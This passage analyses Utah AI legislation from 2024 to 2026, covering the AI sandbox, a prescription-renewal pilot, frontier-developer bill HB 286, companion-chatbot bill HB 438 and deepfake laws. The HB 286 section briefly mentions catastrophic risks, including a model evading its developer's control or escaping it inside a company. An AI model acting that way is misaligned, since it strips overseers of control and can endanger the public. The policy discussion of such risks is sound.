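The bill created joint interpretation agreements, in which the office and another public body clarify how an existing law applies to a company's AI. For instance, a clinic unsure whether a medical records rule covers AI note-taking could get a written answer without asking for an exemption. But the statute doesn't specify whether courts, or agencies that didn't sign the agreement, must accept the interpretation.

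HB 320 also allows two extensions instead of one, so a test can now last three years. The office must audit participants regularly, but the bill sets no frequency and provides no money for the audits. The bill also changes one of the learning laboratory's purposes from encouraging the "development" of AI to encouraging its "responsible deployment." The new wording fits the sandbox better because its agreements mostly concern finished products that companies want to use with patients.

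In HB 320, the Utah Legislature also changed the definition of a regulatory mitigation agreement. The 2024 definition listed relief such as reduced fines and time to fix violations, followed by a general category of other terms. The new definition explicitly allows an agreement to let a company use AI "despite a law or rule" that might impede it, which gives agreements like Doctronic's a firmer legal basis. It no longer covers when a company might owe restitution to users.

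HB 320 repealed the section that required participants to immediately report any incident resulting in consumer harm, a privacy breach or unauthorized use of data. The new statute leaves reporting to the office's rules and to individual agreements.

These replace the old duty only in part. Nolla and Expect Fitness must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The report triggers a pause, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. For the companies that renew prescriptions, the office describes only monthly reports. Legion's reports must include complaints and adverse outcomes, but the office might not hear of an injury for weeks unless Legion's contract sets a faster deadline.

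The old duty also covered any harm to a consumer, while the 24-hour rule covers only severe adverse events. State of Utah slides on AI in medicine list the lack of standard reporting for "near misses, bias, or adverse events" as a regulatory gap. Restoring the repealed sentence would be an easy way to narrow that gap.

### Exporting the model

The American Legislative Exchange Council's model act, based on SB 149, offers other states a template for an AI office and learning laboratory. U.S. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy temporarily waive regulations that hold back AI products. "This is definitely a Utah model," said Chris Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, according to KSL's *Rep. Kennedy*.

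On April 2, 2026, Cullimore attended a meeting that Representative Mike Kennedy hosted for state leaders and Utah's members of Congress. Kennedy wanted a federal sandbox to break the deadlock over President Trump's proposal to replace state AI laws with a national standard. Cullimore said the prescription agreement had brought an influx of businesses that wanted the same approach at the federal level. "I think health care is ripe for disruption right now," he said. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a critic of the Trump proposal, also saw a federal sandbox as a possible compromise.

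The companies' interest makes sense because Utah can't waive federal rules on drugs or medical devices. Kennedy described Utah's system as a template "that already is working," but at about that time, the office said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions about Doctronic.

### Does the sandbox produce better rules?

The Center for Data Innovation argues that a supervised test lets a state measure safety, access and cost to learn where a tool helps and where it needs safeguards. Boyd's office similarly argues for gathering evidence before changing a rule. This approach is more plausible than writing rules for AI medicine from scratch, but so far the laws have not come from such tests.

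The office's research program has a decent record. Its mental health study led to HB 452, and its next completed study, on how to tell authentic media from AI fakes, informed HB 276, a 2026 law on deepfakes and digital labels for images. Neither law depended on results from a company operating under relaxed rules, so Utah could have run the research program without a sandbox. KSL also credits the office's process with the 2025 disclosure rules, but the reason Cullimore gave for those was the burden on small businesses.

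The office has improved its sandbox agreements. Doctronic's now has a stricter threshold and a shorter drug list, and the office has added outside validation of the company's data. The medical board has an AI working group that reviews proposals. But the office could have involved the board before Doctronic launched, and the Aspen Policy Academy had to suggest a framework for standardizing the office's evaluations, according to Government Technology's *Aspen Institute Unveils AI Transparency Suggestions for Utah*.

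On November 24, 2026, the office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published a draft bill on clinical AI that may become the first law to draw directly on the testing agreements. According to Nonalgorithmic, the bill would require a clinician's "meaningful review" of each AI output before it reaches the patient. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count. Systems that act without such a review could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Whoever controls such a system, including its developer, could be sued as a health care provider.

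Neither the second nor the third phase of Doctronic's pilot would meet the draft's definition of meaningful review. The draft therefore follows the medical board's view of what counts as oversight, but still lets the state test systems that lack it. The argument over Doctronic probably shaped the draft more than the pilot's thin data did. Even so, the sandbox made that argument public and focused it on a specific product, and the draft is more precise than anything Utah had before.

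It doesn't explain how a successful system would leave the sandbox. An agreement can last three years at most, and the office itself expires in July 2027 unless lawmakers renew it. Even if Doctronic's AI performed safely throughout, the company would need another change in the law to keep renewing prescriptions without a physician's prior approval.

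## Cullimore's case for regulating the uses of AI and not its development

Cullimore wants states to regulate how businesses use AI and leave the development of AI models mostly alone. In January 2026 he described this position as a "super light touch on the technology and the development of AI," according to KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026). He calls rules on how companies build models "foundational regulation."

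Cullimore gave his reasons most fully in a December 2025 interview, reported in *What Utah leaders say about Trump’s preemption on AI state regulations* (Cabrera, 2025). He said that regulating models can stifle entrepreneurship, and that states that do it are "imposing values that don't necessarily represent all Americans" on the models everyone uses. But states have traditionally managed dealings between businesses and consumers, he said. He also argued that rules on uses can encourage innovation, because they give companies confidence that they are operating within the law. His example was therapy chatbots, which the AI office had studied.

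The argument about innovation largely applies to both kinds of rule, because rules on uses can be burdensome too, as Cullimore found with his own disclosure rules for salons. The argument about values is stronger. A company usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a California rule on training can change what people in Utah get, while a Utah rule on a clinic's chatbot mostly affects Utah.

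Regulating use is hard to separate from regulating development in practice, though. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model is both developer and user, and it may have to retrain the model to obey a rule about what the chatbot tells children. Four disputes in 2025 and 2026 tested the distinction.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the U.S. House passed President Trump's budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. A later Senate version instead required states to pause enforcement of their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in infrastructure grants. Both provisions were forms of preemption, in which federal law or policy overrides or blocks state law.

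Representative Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who used to work at Google, wrote a letter to the state's members of Congress opposing the moratorium. Cullimore signed it, Deseret News reported. He thought the moratorium was drafted so broadly that it might cover Utah's laws, and he pointed out that Congress is supposed to use this kind of budget bill only for budget matters. But he did not object to preemption itself. If Congress wanted to limit the conditions to foundational regulation, he said, "I think that'd be appropriate."

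Fiefia, by contrast, argued that states are laboratories for policy and said "we will not give over our control" to the federal government. Cullimore was mainly defending the kind of law Utah had already passed. If Congress had rewritten the moratorium as Cullimore suggested, Utah could have kept its disclosure rules but might have lost the power to pass the bill on AI developers that Fiefia introduced the following January. Congress eventually dropped the moratorium.

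On December 11, 2025, Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for proposed federal legislation that would leave states free to act on some subjects, including child safety. Cullimore told Cabrera that this "seriously decreases my concerns." He thought Trump was focused more on California, Colorado and New York, which he said were trying to regulate the models themselves. He still worried about executive orders acting as legislation, which he called "not proper" for any administration.

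His description fits California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which put safety duties on the developers of the most advanced models. It fits Colorado's law, which the order singled out, less well. That law bans "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk AI systems and places duties on the businesses that use those systems as well as on the developers. A rule against a biased program rejecting someone's job application is at least partly a rule about use, so Cullimore's distinction between use and development isn't a good reason to dislike Colorado's law, though he may have others.

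According to KSL, Utah Senate leaders said in January 2026 that the White House had "backed away" from suing over the state's approach. But within weeks the White House was trying to stop a Utah bill.

### HB 286: disclosure or control?

Fiefia's HB 286 would have applied mainly to large frontier developers. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a substitute version from January 28, defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained a model using at least 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. The computing threshold is meant to cover only the most powerful models.

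Each of these companies would have to publish a public safety plan on catastrophic risks. The bill defines such a risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control. A company whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would also need a child protection plan.

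Companies would also have to publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new model and report safety incidents to the AI office within 15 days. If a critical incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement or public safety agency. Employees who reported dangers would have legal protection. Fines could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

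Cullimore worried that the bill would influence how companies create future models and could "conflict with the intent of the executive order." He did not reject it outright, but said it needed work to avoid dictating how companies develop AI. Fiefia replied in committee that the bill would leave development alone and only have companies explain how they would protect children and the public, and report any incidents (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*).

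Fiefia understated what the bill required. A company would have to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its plan, so the state could fine it for not following its own plan. The plan would also have to describe how the company uses outsiders to assess its risks and how it protects its unreleased models from theft, which would be difficult for a company that did neither.

But "dictate" is also too strong, because HB 286 would let each company choose its own safety standard, which the state would then hold it to publicly. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. HB 286 would not itself forbid the release, but releasing the model would be a violation if the company's plan promised to hold such a model back. The company could avoid the violation by changing the plan first, and it would then have 30 days to publish the new version and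 explain the change. It would still have to publish a summary of the risk assessment before the release.

In 2025 Cullimore described foundational regulations as those that restrict the kind of technology AI companies can develop. HB 286 contains no such restriction. His 2026 objection relied on a broader test, under which even influencing development counts against a bill. Few AI laws would pass that test, because companies build products with liability in mind.

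HB 286 also dealt with dangers that rules on consumer use can't easily address. Thieves might copy a model before anyone has bought access to it, or a model might escape its developer's control inside the company, and neither case involves a consumer. If someone uses AI to build a weapon, Utah can prosecute that person under the criminal provision in Cullimore's 2024 act, but the harm may already have happened by then.

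Others also raised reasonable objections to the bill. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concern about states legislating on national security. Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, the Utah think tank that praised the state's sandbox, argued that AI companies already respond quickly to market forces and that lawmakers shouldn't regulate from "speculative fears." The market argument is weaker for catastrophic risks than for ordinary defects, because customers can't see the results of a company's internal safety tests. HB 286 would have made companies publish summaries of them.

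A January poll found that more than 90% of Utah voters supported every component of the bill. Public Opinion Strategies conducted the poll for the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, two groups that advocate AI safety laws. The result probably shows that the bill's provisions sound sensible to most people, but it is weak evidence of how voters would respond to those provisions after hearing the case against them.

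### The White House memo

A House committee had unanimously approved HB 286 before the White House publicly opposed it. In *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs declared itself "categorically opposed" to what it called "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." The memo cites no law and names no addressee.

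Axios' *Scoop* described the memo as a letter to Cullimore, whose office did not respond to requests for comment. Receiving the memo doesn't show that he asked for it or agreed with it, and his public position was milder: he thought the bill could be fixed. White House officials also spoke to Fiefia several times over two weeks, urging him not to move the bill forward. According to a source cited by Axios, they offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable.

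Days after the memo, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which put it on hold, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. The House never held a final vote, so the bill didn't reach the Senate and Cullimore couldn't vote on it there. Some accounts wrongly say it was defeated in the Senate.

ParentsRISE!, an online safety campaign group, had urged the governor and legislative leaders to advance HB 286. It called the bill "the bare minimum" and complained that the White House had offered neither specific objections nor amendments. That complaint seems fair. Cullimore, unlike the White House, had at least identified a problem that Fiefia could try to solve by redrafting.

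### HB 438 and companion chatbots

Cullimore was much friendlier to Fiefia's other AI bill, HB 438, which dealt with companion chatbots, programs that simulate a friendship or romance with the user. In January he said the Senate would probably support a chatbot bill because it focused on consumer protection, and he became HB 438's Senate sponsor. The House passed the bill 68 to 1 on February 20.

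A Senate committee then approved the bill 5 to 1. At that hearing, a representative of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, said its members supported protecting young people but found several provisions "unclear, overly prescriptive and difficult to operationalize," according to Citizen Portal's machine-written summary, *Senate committee advances bill to restrict AI “companion” chatbots aimed at children* (2026). The group asked for more time to refine the language.

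On the evening of March 5, the day before the session ended, Cullimore proposed a substitute. It appears to match a version Fiefia had filed that afternoon, so Cullimore probably didn't originate the changes. The table compares the committee's version, published by the Utah State Senate, with the substitute in the Utah Legislature's records.

| Provision | Committee version, March 2 | Cullimore's substitute, March 5 |
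| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots covered | Those that simulate a relationship or feelings and make social conversation beyond the user's task | Only those that also present themselves as mainly for companionship |
| Reminders to minors that they are talking to AI and should take a break | Every hour | Every three hours |
| Encouraging minors to use drugs, have sex, harm themselves or break the law | Prohibited | Operators must take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to prevent it, and to prevent encouragement of eating disorders and dangerous stunts |
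| Tools for parents | None required | Time limits, an off switch, and control over the chatbot's memory and use of data for training |
| Ways to avoid liability | Approved age checks, or meeting design standards set by the AI office | Approved age checks only, with the office to study design standards |

The substitute addressed some of the industry's complaints, particularly about the definition. But the narrower definition would probably have excluded a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, even if a lonely teenager treated it as a friend. The companies could also have used marketing to influence whether they were covered.

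Read literally, the age-check provision in both versions would have protected an operator from liability for breaking any of the special rules for minors, as long as it used an approved method of checking ages. The operator could have identified a user as 14 and then skipped the reminders without being liable. Lawmakers presumably wanted to protect companies that made an honest mistake about someone's age, but the text went further. The separate rule against encouraging suicide or self-harm would still have applied, because it covered users of all ages.

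The Senate rejected the substitute that night by 15 votes to 12, with two members absent, according to the Better Utah Institute. The bill needed three more votes, so fitting Cullimore's distinction was evidently not enough to pass a bill in the chamber where he was majority leader. PBS Utah's *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature* (2026) attributes the failure of HB 286 and HB 438 to concerns over some of their provisions.

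HB 438 also complicates the distinction between regulating AI's uses and regulating its development. It would have set how often companies had to interrupt a conversation, what their chatbots must not encourage and which controls they had to offer parents. These requirements were more specific than anything in HB 286, which mostly let developers write their own plans. Of the two bills, Cullimore supported the one that would have interfered more with product design.

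He could answer that a company can add reminders and parental controls without changing the underlying model, and that HB 438 protected only Utah residents. HB 286 would have imposed duties on developers wherever they trained their models. This answer defends his position better than the claim that HB 286 dictated development, but it makes the distinction between use and development mostly about which government should act, and it gives no reason for Congress not to regulate developers.

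### Deepfakes and defamation

Cullimore's own SB 256, the Utah Legislature's *Identity Protection Modifications* (2026), was an easier case. It clarifies that defamation law covers content created with AI. That includes deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings that show people doing or saying things they never did. Like SB 149, which stopped businesses from blaming their chatbots, SB 256 applies existing law to AI and puts no duty on whoever built the model.

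The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints backed the bill, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS Church-backed A.I. bill would make it easier to sue over damaging* (2026). Cullimore told the Senate that a deepfake can seriously damage a reputation even when the victim can't quantify the harm in dollars, which weakens a defamation claim. The bill was meant to let victims sue without proving a financial loss. It also recognizes an exclusive right to one's own identity in non-commercial content.

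Before suing, the victim must notify the publisher. If the publisher removes the content within ten days, the victim can recover only actual damages. This gives publishers a reason to remove it, but a fake video can spread widely in that time. A victim whose video came down after nine days would face much the same difficulty that Cullimore described, because the harm would be real but hard to measure in money.

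SB 256 passed the Senate 26 to 0 and the House 73 to 0, and Governor Cox signed it on March 26, 2026, according to the Better Utah Institute.

HB 276, the session's other deepfake law, comes closer to regulating AI development. Cullimore carried it in the Senate for Representative Ariel Defay. According to the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026), it bars image-generating services and platforms from distributing fake intimate images unless they obtain and verify the consent of the person depicted. A service that can't verify consent will probably have to build its product to refuse such requests. Cullimore was therefore willing to support a law that shapes how companies design AI products, at least when the harm was specific and the victim identifiable.

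### After the 2026 session

Fiefia said he would keep refining HB 286 with industry and others between sessions, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. Cox listed the failure of HB 438 among his frustrations and hoped lawmakers would pass a version in 2027. He sounded much like Cullimore on developers, telling PBS Utah, "We should not be regulating AI in a way that prevents its development," and adding that some bills in Utah had tried to stifle innovation.

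In September 2026, Cox asked Congress for safety reporting and whistleblower protection, which were also central to HB 286. The same month, Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, told lawmakers that the state does not need an extinction plan yet.

Cox's request is compatible with Cullimore's view that states should not regulate model development, and it would avoid separate reporting rules in every state. Cox also accepts that developers should have some of the duties HB 286 proposed. But a state that leaves those duties to federal law cannot control when they begin, so Utah still has to decide what to do while it waits for Congress.
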